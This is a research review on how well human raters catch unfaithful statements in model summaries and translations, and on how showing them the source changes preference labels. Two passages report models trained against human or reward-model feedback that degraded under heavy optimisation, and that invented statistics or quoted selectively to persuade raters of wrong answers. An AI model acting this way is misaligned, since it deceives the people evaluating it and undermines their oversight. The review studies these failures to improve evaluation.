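Heavy training against the reward model also made the summaries worse. With an earlier version of the reward model, raters liked the summaries better at first, but liked them less as training continued. Eventually, the summaries with the highest reward scores were the ones raters liked least.

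### Why the outcomes differed

Better management of raters may explain why the 2020 model summarized well when the 2019 model mostly copied, and one comparison supports this. In 2019, raters chose the first three sentences of a Reddit post over the poster's own summary 97% of the time, even though the opening of a post is rarely a good summary, since people tend to start with background and put the question last. In 2020, this kind of copying did poorly with raters on Reddit posts. What raters rewarded seems to have changed, although Stiennon and colleagues had also removed very short and very long reference summaries from the data, which made the remaining ones harder to beat.

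The 2020 raters still preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its reference summary, and the researchers checked whether this was a mistake. Among 143 comparisons, they found 20 in which the copied sentences won by at least three points. In 13 of these the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it stated something not in the article. News sites write these summaries as highlights for people who have already seen the headline, which the dataset leaves out. The raters had read the articles and were right to mark such references down, so some of the 84% preference for copying on news in 2019 may also have been deserved.

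The absence of copying in 2020 may also be due to the starting model. Stiennon and colleagues began preference training with a model that had already learned from human-written summaries. When Ziegler and colleagues did the same in 2019, with their own raters, whole-sentence copying on Reddit fell from 71% to 6%. The change of starting model could therefore account for most of the difference in copying between the two projects.

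The starting point explains the difference in quality less well. Only 11 of 30 Reddit summaries from the 2019 model that started this way were accurate, and raters preferred the copier. The 2020 models were also larger, and their summaries were shorter, at most 48 tokens instead of 75. The 2020 raters compared two summaries instead of four, wrote interpretations first and had far more contact with the researchers. Because so much changed at once, it is impossible to tell how much each change contributed. Showing raters the source is not enough to produce labels that reward faithful paraphrase, since the 2019 raters had it too.

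### What drove the labels

OpenAI released the 2020 comparisons, which let other researchers study what raters had rewarded. Hu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *DecipherPref*, sampled 5,000 of the Reddit pairs. They used GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, to split each summary into single facts, check each fact against the post and label the summary with factors such as "fluent", "long" or "two hallucinated facts". They then treated the factors like players in a league. When raters preferred one summary, each of its factors counted as beating each of the other summary's factors, and factors that both summaries shared cancelled out. From these results they estimated a strength $p_i$ for every factor, defined so that factor $i$ beats factor $j$ with probability

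$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

The strongest factor was serving the same purpose as the post (0.074), followed by being unambiguous (0.059), matching the post's style (0.050) and being fluent (0.043). Having no hallucinated facts ranked seventh (0.038). The weakest factor was having three or more hallucinated facts (0.007).

By the formula, "no hallucinated facts" beats "three or more" about 85% of the time and "two" about 73% of the time. A single hallucinated fact was not among the ten strongest or ten weakest factors, so its strength is between 0.017 and 0.032, and "none" beats "one" between 54% and 69% of the time. On these estimates, raters with the post in view would penalize a single error like Summary B's only mildly, and good prose could easily make up for it.

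This analysis has several limitations. In a manual check of 50 summaries, GPT-4 was right about hallucinations 89% of the time, and its mistakes would make the effect of hallucinations look smaller than it was. The factors also tend to occur together, since fluent summaries were more often free of hallucinations, but the method treats each factor as a separate player. Low penalties don't prove that raters were careless, because the instructions ranked essence and clarity above accuracy. However, raters didn't follow that order closely, since style is last in the instructions but came third in the analysis.

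Hu and colleagues ran the same analysis on the seven-point ratings of overall quality. For news summaries, length was the strongest factor, and having no hallucinated facts ranked tenth. Those raters also had the article to check against.

A preference label doesn't record why the rater made the choice, so this kind of reconstruction is necessary. Ziegler and colleagues had already suggested asking raters to describe what was wrong with a summary, or to correct it, instead of ranking several. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) did this with posts from the same Reddit dataset in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*. For each post, a rater compared two summaries, then described the most important shortcoming of a third, whether in coverage, accuracy, coherence or something else. The rater also wrote an ideal summary of up to 48 tokens, which is hard to do without reading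 the post.

Other people preferred the raters' summaries to the posters' own 72% of the time, so the raters had evidently understood the posts. On selected comparisons, raters and researchers agreed 81% of the time. Scheurer and colleagues then had a language model revise the third summary using the feedback, and trained on the revisions. If a rater chooses Summary A over Summary B, the rater may have noticed the wrong sum or may just prefer short sentences. A written note that the landlord wants only $300 identifies the error, and the model can correct it directly.

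## Experiments that compare ratings with and without the source

The two OpenAI projects could not measure the effect of showing raters the source. To measure it, researchers would give two groups of raters the same outputs and the same question, but show the source to only one group. The closest published experiments also changed something else, such as the question or the kind of rater, and most asked about overall quality rather than faithfulness.

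### News summaries rated with and without the article

The closest match for summaries is in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, which used 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles, each summarized by 12 systems. Crowd workers saw all the summaries of an article in one task and scored each from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with three workers per summary. They rated how good each summary seemed when the source was hidden, and how well it covered the article's key points when the source was visible.

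The researchers averaged each system's scores over the 100 articles, then correlated the 12 source-hidden averages with the 12 source-visible ones. To compare scores for single summaries, they also correlated the two sets of scores within each article and averaged those correlations over all the articles.

| Scores compared | Correlation, system averages | Correlation, single summaries |
|---|---|---|
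| Without the article and with it | 0.926 | 0.526 |
| Without the article and summary length | 0.833 | 0.431 |
| With the article and summary length | 0.875 | 0.545 |
| With the article and similarity to the reference summary | −0.247 | 0.070 |

Workers liked almost exactly the same systems whether or not they saw the article, and in both cases those systems tended to write longer summaries.

A second comparison included GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI had tuned on human demonstrations and on outputs that people rated highly. GPT-3 had the highest average rating both without the article (3.72) and with it (3.76). The human-written reference summaries had the lowest, at 2.85 and 2.94. The three other systems ranked in the same order both times, and showing the article changed none of the five averages by more than 0.09.

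Raters also agreed less with each other when they had read the article. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.35 with the source hidden and 0.22 with it visible.

The researchers also looked at four raters who each scored about 20 articles. A rater's source-visible scores had an average correlation of 0.404 with the same rater's source-hidden scores, but only 0.188 with other people's source-visible scores. For these four, a rater's own scores without the article were a better predictor of their scores with it than other people's source-visible scores were.

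The researchers warn that raters' general preferences may be driving scores that are supposed to depend on the article. Raters may like a certain kind of summary, perhaps a long and smooth one, and still like it after reading the source. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which tracked raters' reading with a mouse-tracking interface, suggests how this could happen. Raters reread the response they chose more than the one they rejected, possibly to confirm their choice. A rater who reads the article in the same way will look for support for a favourite summary and seldom look for its mistakes.

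### What the 0.926 leaves open

The researchers did not ask raters about faithfulness in either version, or tell those who had the article to look for false details. The summaries may also have contained few false details. Two of the 12 systems built their summaries from the article's own sentences, and the researchers did not count unfaithful statements in the other systems' summaries.

The preference for length also doesn't necessarily mean that raters neglected the article. A long summary merely seems informative to raters who can't see the article, but raters who can see it and are scoring coverage may be right to prefer a long summary, because longer summaries tend to cover more. The system with the longest summaries included 44% of the facts in the human-written references, and the system with the shortest included 36%. Raters given the article could therefore have read it carefully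 and still produced nearly the same ranking. If length were the only thing the two sets of averages shared, their correlation would be about 0.73 (0.833 × 0.875), so length could account for much of the match but probably not all of it.

System averages can also hide changes in the ratings of single summaries. Suppose every system makes a serious error in one summary out of ten, and raters with the article catch every error and take off two points. Because all systems make errors equally often, every average falls by 0.2, and the correlation between the averages with and without the article doesn't change.

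Preference labels compare single outputs, so the lower correlation of 0.526 is more relevant to training. Seeing the article may have changed many scores, but the scores were so noisy that it's hard to tell. Agreement between raters was only 0.35 and 0.22, so averages of three ratings would correlate at about 0.53 even if both versions measured exactly the same quality. This ceiling is a rough estimate because it assumes that different people did the two tasks. In fact, the raters came from one pool and some did both, which pushes the correlation up because they bring the same personal tastes to each task.

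Twelve systems is a small sample too. If they are treated as a sample from a larger population of systems, the 95% interval around 0.926 runs from about 0.75 to 0.98, which is still a strong correlation. The four-rater analysis is weaker evidence. Raters agreed so little about coverage that other people's scores would have been a poor guide in any case, and the result doesn't show whether raters skimmed the article or read it closely and kept their opinion.

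The study therefore gives good evidence that showing raters an article does little to change which systems they prefer when the question is broad and nobody tells them to check facts. But it gives almost no evidence about how raters would choose between summaries like the two about the landlord, where the better-written one has the wrong sum.

### Judging the summary before seeing the article

Two other summarization projects showed raters the summary first and the source later. In *SEAHORSE* (2023), a Google collection of about 96,000 rated summaries in six languages, trained full-time raters first saw only the summary and judged whether it was comprehensible, free of repetition and grammatical. They then saw the article and judged whether it supported everything in the summary, and whether the summary captured the main ideas and was concise.

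Raters found 97% of the human-written reference summaries comprehensible and 91% grammatical, but judged only 54% to be fully supported by the article. The ranking of the systems also changed once raters saw the article. Before that, mT5, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on the task, did better than PaLM, a much larger model given only one example. Raters called 96% of mT5's summaries comprehensible and 88% grammatical, compared with 88% and 79% of PaLM's. After seeing the article, they judged 71% of PaLM's summaries to be supported, compared with 55% of mT5's. PaLM often copied from the article, which makes a summary faithful but not necessarily good.

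A rater who saw only the summaries would have had reason to favour mT5. But raters never chose between summaries or gave an overall score, so *SEAHORSE* cannot show how many would have changed their preference. It does suggest that asking a specific question helps raters agree. Agreement on whether the article supported the summary reached an alpha of 0.47, higher than for grammar (0.35) and about twice the figure in *Revisiting the Gold Standard* for scores given with the source visible. The raters' training and the simpler answers (yes, no or unsure) probably also raised agreement.

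In *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) collected preferences from seven professional proofreaders, who ranked news summaries by the language models GPT-4, StableLM and FlanT5. The proofreaders made all their rankings before seeing the article, which appeared only on the next page, with questions about factuality.

The proofreaders' preferences depended heavily on the question they were asked. When they ranked summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles overall, StableLM beat GPT-4 on 21% of the articles. When they ranked them by which best captured the main details of the event, StableLM won on 76% according to the paper's text, or 69% according to its chart. It won on 5% when they ranked them by which had the fewest unnecessary details. The proofreaders had not yet seen the articles, so they couldn't know what the main details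 were. They probably favored the summary with the most details, whether or not the article supported them.

In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, the question changed along with the source. If changing the question alone can reverse a ranking, the two changes may have had separate effects that partly cancelled out. Shaib and colleagues could have isolated the effect of the source by asking for a second ranking after showing the article, but they asked only about factuality. The proofreaders did not agree well on factuality either. For the same articles, Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, ranged from 0.13 to 0.52 between pairs of proofreaders. Shaib and colleagues suggest that some proofreaders tolerated minor errors more than others, or that judging factuality was mentally demanding.

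### Confident errors with the source on screen

Summaries can differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell whether raters respond to style or substance. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, deliberately varied the style by giving language models a hidden instruction to respond either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowd workers then marked errors in the responses, and the researchers checked a subset themselves.

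Workers always saw the full request, including any source. A third of the requests contained a news article to summarize, and another third contained a product specification to turn into a description. The rest were "how to" questions with no source. The relevant error type is inconsistency, where a response misrepresents or changes information from the request. Workers judged factuality separately and were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.

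| Style instruction | Inconsistent, workers | Inconsistent, researchers | Factually wrong, workers | Factually wrong, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 15.2% | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 8.5% | 14.6% | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative | 2.6% | 19.3% | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the authoritative responses, while the workers found the fewest there. Relative to the researchers, workers undercounted both error types by about six percentage points more than they did for responses in the default style. The confident tone affected their judgements of inconsistency even though they could check these against the request on screen.

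These figures are not detection rates, because the workers may not have flagged the same responses as the researchers. The researchers' sample also had only about 60 responses per style, so each of their percentages is based on roughly six to fourteen errors, and they admit that they weren't strictly unbiased judges. If they combined the workers' answers by majority, as in their first experiment, an error that only one worker in four noticed would not have been counted. But the direction of the results fits the theory that raters rely on surface qualities when they don't find a fault.

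In that first experiment, Hosking and colleagues asked one group of workers to mark ten types of error and another to give overall scores from 1 to 5. They then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer had the largest effect, while factual errors and inconsistencies had much smaller ones. This agrees with the mild penalties that Hu and colleagues estimated from OpenAI's labels.

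Some pairs included a response to a different request, and workers rated it lower than the other response more than 97% of the time, so they had not simply ignored the request. They also marked these responses as factually wrong more often, although answering the wrong request does not make a response less true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers formed a quick overall impression and let it influence their answers about particular errors. Such a rater would immediately notice a summary of the wrong article but could easily miss one wrong number in a summary of the right one.

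Workers who had marked the errors also gave overall scores, and for almost every error type these scores tracked the errors more closely than the scores of workers who had never seen the list. Hosking and colleagues treat this as a priming bias, but it could be useful to a team that wants preference labels to reflect faithfulness, since asking about errors first seems to make them count for more. The study had no source-hidden group, so it can't show how much worse the workers would have done without seeing the request.

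### Translations rated with and without the original

Translation researchers have more directly compared ratings made with and without the source. People who read only the target language can rate how well a translation reads, but they cannot check whether it preserves the meaning of the original.

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) had professional translators choose between human and machine translations of Chinese news into English. Four raters saw the Chinese text and chose the translation that better expressed its meaning. Four others saw only the translations and chose the one in better English. The percentages leave out ties.

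| Text compared | Preferred the human translation, source visible | Preferred the human translation, source hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 46% (86 of 189) | 62% (106 of 172) |
| Whole documents | 58% (104 of 178) | 69% (99 of 143) |

Raters who didn't see the source picked the human translation more often than raters who did. This surprised the researchers, who assumed that the human translations were better but expected hiding the source to help the machine, because they thought its main strength was fluency. If the human translations were better, seeing the source made these raters worse at finding the better translation.

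Läubli and colleagues suggest that the machine translated more literally, and that raters whose native language was Chinese found literal English more acceptable with the Chinese text beside it. Staged reveal addresses a similar worry, that people who know the source forgive awkward output. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), a longer account of the experiment, reports that the source-visible raters were Chinese-to-English translators, while the source-hidden raters were native English revisers. Because different people answered different questions, the source itself may have had little to do with the gap.

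Picinini and Castilho (2025), in *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, asked four professional translators to rate machine translations from English into Brazilian Portuguese and mark the errors. The translators first saw the whole translated document without the source. A week later, they answered the same questions with the English original also in view. When they evaluated a single system, the average rating was 3.7 out of 5 without the source and 3.8 with it, and the average number of errors marked rose from 24 to 29. When they compared two systems, they preferred the same one both times, by almost the same margin.

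Picinini and Castilho then went through all 333 reported errors and judged that 325, or 98%, could be found from the translation alone. Some were words that made no sense in context, such as a term for an indoor wall applied to the Great Wall of China. Others were grammatical errors or phrases left in English. They therefore recommend rating without the source as a cheaper method, and suggest that it could also be used for AI-generated text in a single language.

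The eight remaining errors, which a reader could not find without the source, matter most for grounded generation. In one, a "steep" mountain ridge became an "incredible" one. In another, the system dropped a sentence saying that customers need an account to bid in an auction. Both translations read well. Six of the eight errors (75%) were major, compared with 44% of the errors that a reader could find without the source. Eight errors are too few for a firm conclusion, but errors that a reader can't detect from the translation alone can still be major.

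The 98% is also the share of errors that a reader could find in principle, whether or not the translators found them. Individual counts varied a lot. One translator marked 6 errors in the single-system test without the source and 17 with it, while another, working on a different test, went from 29 to 13. Every translator worked without the source first, so the results with the source may reflect practice or memory. The translators reported that working with the source took more time but slightly less effort, and made them more confident.

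*Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) argues that ratings collected without the source cannot measure whether a translation is adequate, because adequacy is a relation between two texts. In its example, the original leaves open which of two men had his proposal rejected, and the translation names one of them. A rater who sees only the translation cannot tell that this information was added, however carefully they read.

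This problem should be worse for summaries by current language models than for the translations in the 2025 study. Many of those translation errors were visible without the source because the machine's Portuguese was clumsy. As systems write better, a larger share of their errors should be detectable only by checking the source.

### The missing reward-model experiment

These studies measured ratings but did not use them to train models. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have trained reward models on the same pairs of outputs labelled once with the source and once without it. The closest studies either vary what the reward model reads or use only labels from raters who saw the source.

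*Increasing the Difficulty of Automatically Generated Questions via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares reward models that predict which of two reading-comprehension questions is harder. A model given the passage predicted the label correctly 70.7% of the time, compared with 63.7% for a model without it. Both models used the same labels, so the gain shows only that a reward model can use the passage. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) reports that models judging preferences often ignore context added to their input, even when it is strongly worded. The reward model in *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) was trained on labels from people who checked every sentence of an answer against supporting documents, but no second group labeled the answers without the documents.

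The missing experiment would start with pairs in which one output is faithful and the other contains a known error, such as the $900 in Summary B. In some pairs, the unfaithful output would be better written. Researchers would randomly assign raters to see the source or not, and ask both groups the same question. They would then train two identical reward models, one on each group's labels, and give both models the source as input.

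The experiment would first compare how often each group preferred the faithful output. In the illustrative model from the theory section, the rate was 35% without the source and 63% with it, for raters who caught 60% of errors and wrongly flagged 20% of faithful outputs. About 50 independent labels per group would usually be enough to detect a difference that large. If general taste dominates as strongly as *Revisiting the Gold Standard* suggests, the difference might be only a few points, and detecting a change from 50% to 55% would take about 1,600 labels per group.

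The second result would be how the two reward models score new pairs that differ in a single fact. If the labels differed but the reward models scored these pairs alike, the source would have helped the raters without helping the training. Researchers could then train a summarizing model against each reward model and count the unfaithful statements in each model's summaries. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes how to track such a change during training by generating a fixed set of faithful and unfaithful summaries and measuring how strongly the model prefers each kind at successive stages.

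A third group would make the comparison fairer to source-hidden rating. This group would also rate without the source, but would label more pairs, until its labels had cost as much as those of the group that read the source.

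## How many unfaithful statements raters catch with the source in view

A rater who can read the source can still miss an unfaithful statement or flag a faithful one. To count these mistakes, researchers need to compare the rater's labels with something more reliable, such as an expert's verdict or errors planted on purpose. Few studies include such a check, and those that do differ widely in their raters and sources.

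### What trained annotators can find

Maynez and colleagues gave their raters close to ideal conditions. They trained fluent English speakers and ran two pilot rounds first. Each rater read a BBC news article and a one-sentence summary of it, then marked any words that the article did not support. The paper's example article has about 750 words. Raters were told to ignore the summary's overall quality and look only for hallucinations. The study collected five summaries for each of 500 articles, and three raters judged each summary. Models wrote four of the five, and the fifth was the BBC journalist's own opening sentence.

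The annotators found hallucinations in 73–79% of the models' summaries. Between 17% and 20% of the summaries misrepresented something in the article (intrinsic hallucinations), and 63–72% added something that wasn't there (extrinsic hallucinations). Only 7% of the journalists' sentences misrepresented the article. They added information even more often than the models' summaries did, at 73%, because an opening sentence often gives facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat.

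A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three annotators marked at least one word in common, so one person's careless marks did little to inflate these rates. Agreement on individual words was good (kappa 0.67 to 0.73).

Annotators then used Wikipedia and Google to check whether the hallucinated summaries were true anyway. Even for the best model, all three annotators judged only about one in ten of the summaries with additions to be true. A rater who accepted true additions would still have rejected most of these summaries.

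Nobody planted errors in the summaries or rechecked the words that annotators left unmarked, so the share of errors they missed is unknown. Many of the errors were also crude by today's standards. In one model's summary, Sadiq Khan was a former mayor of London, but in the article he was a likely candidate. The study does show that trained people with a short article and a single question can find many errors and largely agree on where they are.

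### Crowd workers and experts

Most teams hire crowd workers, who get less training. *SummEval* had both crowd workers and experts rate the same summaries with the article on screen. Five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers and three people who had written about summarization rated summaries that 16 models wrote of 100 news articles. They gave each summary four scores, including one for consistency, meaning faithfulness to the article. The crowd workers had each completed at least 10,000 approved tasks and earned about $12 an hour.

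*HaRiM+* (2022), a paper on automatic scoring that reuses these ratings, plotted the two groups' average scores and found that the workers' scores looked unrelated to the experts'. *SummEval* also reports that the experts separated good summaries from bad ones on consistency more clearly than the workers did. The experts' average consistency scores ranged from 3.27 out of 5 for the weakest model to 4.99. Four systems that built summaries from the article's own sentences all averaged at least 4.97, so the experts rarely marked faithful summaries as unfaithful.

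Expertise alone doesn't explain the difference in quality. When the experts worked independently, they agreed less than the crowd workers did (an alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.49). Their agreement reached 0.71 only after a second round, in which they saw each other's scores and rechecked those that differed by more than two points. Some of that rise is automatic, since people who can see each other's scores tend to converge. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) concludes from the same dataset that only experts are suitable for this work, partly because they agree better on which systems pick the most relevant content. But if that comparison used the final scores, only the experts had had a chance to revise theirs.

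Readers of published studies often can't judge how good the raters were. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) cites a 2022 count in which only 7 of 71 papers on human evaluation of summaries described any quality control.

### Crowd workers who flagged too much

Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, measured false alarms directly. They studied "highlights", single selling points that a language model writes for a travel website from a hotel's description. They hired 124 native English speakers through Prolific, a site for recruiting study participants, and gave each one ten highlights with the matching descriptions. The workers marked any words they considered incorrect, misleading or impossible to check against the description. Two workers checked each of the 496 highlights.

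Two of every worker's ten items were attention checks with an obvious error. In one, a highlight for a hotel in Dubai mentioned views across the Hudson River to New Jersey. Only 24% of workers passed the checks, even though the researchers had run three pilots and offered a bonus for passing of £4.60 an hour on top of the £8 base rate. A worker could presumably fail by missing the planted error or by also marking correct text.

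Hotel industry specialists then reviewed 60 of the workers' marks, 20 of each type, and found that 32 (53%) were on text that contained no error. These mistaken marks were more common for longer descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked details as unsupported when they couldn't quickly find them in the description. The instructions had encouraged workers to use the browser's search function.

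If the 60 marks are typical, workers flagged very roughly a quarter of the faithful highlights, close to the 20% assumed in the earlier model of one comparison. The specialists didn't review text workers left unmarked, so the study has no matching figure for missed errors.

Raters did better on a simpler task. In an earlier dataset, 30 people judged whether each of 120 highlights had a hallucination, a contradiction, both or neither. Between 19 and 22 of the 30 passed the attention check. That task had one check instead of two and didn't ask people to mark the exact words, so the pass rates aren't strictly comparable. Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that crowd workers are unsuitable for tasks with long inputs and partly subjective judgements.

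### Planted flaws that unhurried raters missed

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) is one of the few papers to measure missed errors directly. Raters at OpenAI read passages of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens (about 1,500 to 2,900 words) from stories, Wikipedia and news sites. Each passage came with a question about one aspect of it, such as the setting of a story, and an answer of up to a paragraph. The raters had to write down every flaw they could find in the answer, with no time limit. The researchers asked them to take long enough to cover all possible criticisms at least 90% of the time, but let them skip parts of the passage they didn't need.

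Some answers came from a model and others from people. For each question, the person who wrote an honest answer also wrote a misleading one, with a flaw meant to be hard to detect. The same person later checked whether raters found that flaw and whether their other criticisms were valid.

Half of the raters also saw eight criticisms written by a language model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

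| Measure | Without model criticisms | With model criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws that raters found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per misleading answer | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Model-written answers with at least one criticism | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written answers, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

Unaided raters caught only 27% of the planted flaws, despite having the passage and as much time as they wanted. The standard error on both detection rates is 5 points, so the improvement with help is unlikely to be chance. Under the earlier model, a 27% detection rate is barely enough for the labels to favour the faithful output, and only if raters never flag flaws that aren't there.

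The share of valid criticisms hardly changed when raters saw the model's suggestions, so the extra criticisms mostly describe real flaws rather than bad suggestions that raters accepted. The 24-point rise for model-written answers suggests that unaided raters also miss many flaws that nobody planted, but this evidence is weaker because nobody checked those criticisms independently.

The person who wrote the answer judged about a quarter of the unaided raters' criticisms invalid. That person had one flaw in mind and may have been too quick to dismiss others.

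The 27% probably understates how often raters catch ordinary errors, because the writers were trying to fool them. It also covers omissions and other flaws, so it doesn't measure only how many false statements raters catch. Saunders and colleagues first tried to measure how help affects comparisons between answers, which would have been closer to preference labelling, but found that task harder to work with.

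### Three minutes with a long story

Wen and colleagues gave their raters a longer text and much less time. Raters saw the whole passage alongside the question and the model's argument, but the passage averaged about 3,750 words and they had only three minutes. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, they could read less than a fifth of it. They had to search for the relevant part, and on average they used all their time.

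The raters were better than a typical crowd. The researchers hired 45 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, through the freelancing site Upwork. After ten practice items they kept 35, dropping people who were often wrong, especially those who blindly agreed with the model. Raters earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

The starting model's arguments already gave these raters trouble. They misjudged 42.9% of its outputs in one setting and 40.8% in the other, when guessing between two answers would be wrong about half the time. After reinforcement learning, the error rates rose to 58.5% and 48.2%. (Raters could answer "not sure", which the researchers counted as rejecting the model's answer, so the comparison with guessing is approximate.)

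The earlier objection, that the reward models never received the story, applies to the rise in errors but not to the figures from before training, which are more useful here. Wen and colleagues' raters rejected or were unsure about 59% and 53% of the starting model's wrong answers, about twice the detection rate of Saunders and colleagues' unaided raters, despite having far less time. But Wen and colleagues' raters judged a single answer as right or wrong, with the only alternative printed next to it, while Saunders and colleagues' raters had to look for an unknown flaw anywhere in a paragraph.

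The trained models' arguments show what a rater can miss with the source on screen. In some arguments, the models invented evidence. One model made up statistics, and the rater wrote that these showed the answer was correct. The starting model also invented evidence, but it was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In other arguments, the trained models selectively quoted real fragments of the story. This is harder to catch because a rater who looks for the quotation will find it.

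In another test on 160 questions, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only for choosing the right answer. Raters' acceptance of wrong answers then rose much less, probably because the reward did not depend on how persuasive the model's arguments were.

### Errors and borderline cases

Raters sometimes disagree because one of them missed something, and sometimes because the output is unclear or the instructions don't specify how much outside knowledge the output may use.

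*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) included labels for such cases. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, marked problems in 660 summaries of 66 short passages. Half of the passages were between 106 and 380 words long. Annotators could label a problem "unwanted", "benign" (unsupported but true or reasonable, so that a reader would accept it) or "questionable" (people may differ on whether it is a hallucination). When an annotator selected text, the annotation tool highlighted the sentences in the passage closest to it in meaning.

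Even so, first-round agreement was sometimes no better than chance, with an alpha as low as 0. The annotators then discussed their differences and were encouraged to keep their original judgments if they were confident. Afterwards, alpha was 0.75 when the researchers compared only clearly faithful summaries with clearly unfaithful ones. It fell to 0.58 when they counted "questionable" as a separate category and treated "benign" as faithful. Much of the first-round disagreement therefore came from one annotator noticing something another had missed, and Bao and colleagues say that even experienced professionals can miss these errors. They had deliberately chosen summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed, so annotators would probably have less trouble with easier summaries.

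Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* that "benign" and "questionable" are too vague to apply consistently. They define their categories by what follows from the source document $D$ alone and from $D$ together with outside knowledge $E$. In the table, $s$ is a sentence of the summary, $\vDash$ means "logically implies" and $\neg s$ means that $s$ is false. The examples refer to the landlord post.

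| Category | Condition | Example | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | $D \vDash s$, and every event, relation and state in $s$ has an equivalent in $D$ | The landlord wants to keep $300. | 63% |
| Implicitly supported | $D \vDash s$, but not every part has an equivalent in $D$ | The landlord wants a third of the deposit. | 13% |
| Out-dependent | $D \nvDash s$, but $D \cup E \vDash s$ | Small claims courts handle disputes over small sums. | 8% |
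| Fabricated | $D$ implies neither $s$ nor $\neg s$, and $D \cup E \nvDash s$ | A roommate also saw the stain. | 11% |
| Contradicting | $D \vDash \neg s$ | The landlord wants the whole deposit. | about 3% |
| Ambiguous | Different readings of $s$ fall into different categories | The poster photographed the stain that the landlord complained about in March. | under 1% |

The last example is ambiguous because "in March" could refer to the photograph, which the post supports, or to the complaint, which it doesn't. The shares come from 2,044 sentences in 412 summaries of *FaithBench* passages. More recent models wrote new summaries for some of the passages. Two graduate students in language processing labelled the sentences and reviewed each other's work. They then rechecked most of the labels where at least one of five language models gave a different one.

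In one case that depends on outside knowledge, the source says that Jack Nicklaus was the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963, and the summary says that he was the youngest to win the Masters Tournament. A rater who follows golf knows that the Masters winner gets a green jacket and will probably accept the sentence. Another rater may flag it, though neither has misread the source.

Some of the relabelled passages also contain errors that annotators had earlier treated as ambiguous. An article about the same tournament reports five holes-in-one in a day, which equalled a record from 2002. A summary says that the golfer Camilo Villegas tied the record by scoring two. Three of the four *FaithBench* annotators had called this benign or questionable, but Ding and colleagues call it fabricated because the record was for the day's total of five.

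The new labels are also open to dispute. One article says that a jet ignored Turkey's warnings to leave "its airspace", and a summary says the airspace was Syrian. The *FaithBench* annotators all called the summary wrong, but Ding and colleagues call it ambiguous because "its" can be read in more than one way. Most readers would probably take the airspace to be Turkey's and agree with the *FaithBench* annotators.

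### How often recent models make errors

Ding and colleagues found that about 6% of the sentences in GPT-5's summaries were unfaithful. The rate was 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model from Anthropic, and 29% for Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. Some of the source passages were written to trick models into hallucinating, so the rates on ordinary texts are probably lower. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

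The summaries averaged about five sentences. At a rate of 6% per sentence, about 27% of GPT-5's summaries would contain at least one unfaithful sentence if errors were spread evenly and independently. Pairs with one faithful and one unfaithful output, like the landlord example, would still be fairly common.

When errors are less common, false alarms make up a larger share of raters' flags. Suppose 27% of summaries are unfaithful, and raters catch 60% of these and wrongly flag 20% of the others. Then 47% of their flags would be wrong. This helps explain the 53% that the hotel specialists found, since most of the highlights in that study were probably fine.

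The remaining errors are also hard for automatic detectors to find, even though software doesn't tire or skim. The best detector that Ding and colleagues tested, GPT-5 with access to web pages saved during the labelling, caught 69% of the unfaithful sentences. About a third of the sentences it flagged were faithful.

Most errors in recent summaries are still additions. Across all the models Ding and colleagues studied, fabricated sentences outnumbered contradicting ones by more than three to one, and Maynez and colleagues found a similar ratio in 2020. Most of the errors raters need to catch are therefore the kind that takes longer to confirm.

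### Which errors raters find

None of these studies reports detection rates by error type, so any comparison between types has to rely on indirect evidence.

Wrong names, wrong numbers and invented events should be the easiest errors to find, because raters know what to look for. Maynez and colleagues' annotators found many such errors in single sentences and largely agreed on them. But raters find these errors only if they check for them. Wen and colleagues' raters accepted invented statistics when they had only three minutes, and most of Schmidtová and colleagues' workers failed checks as obvious as one that placed the Hudson River in Dubai.

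Omissions are harder to catch. A rater who is marking unsupported words in a summary has nothing to mark when the landlord's Friday deadline is missing, and studies that count only unfaithful statements don't measure omissions. Saunders and colleagues did count them, and found that raters who received a model's criticisms reported many more coverage problems and somewhat more accuracy problems. This suggests that unaided raters had mostly been missing omissions, but most of the model's criticisms were about coverage, so raters also had more help finding those problems.

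There is less evidence on changes of emphasis. The closest category in the hotel study was "misleading", meaning information taken out of context. Workers applied it to 19% of highlights, compared with 7% for statements that contradicted the description, but so many of their marks were wrong that these shares are unreliable. Wen and colleagues' examples of selective quotation are better evidence that a true detail can make a false impression harder to notice.

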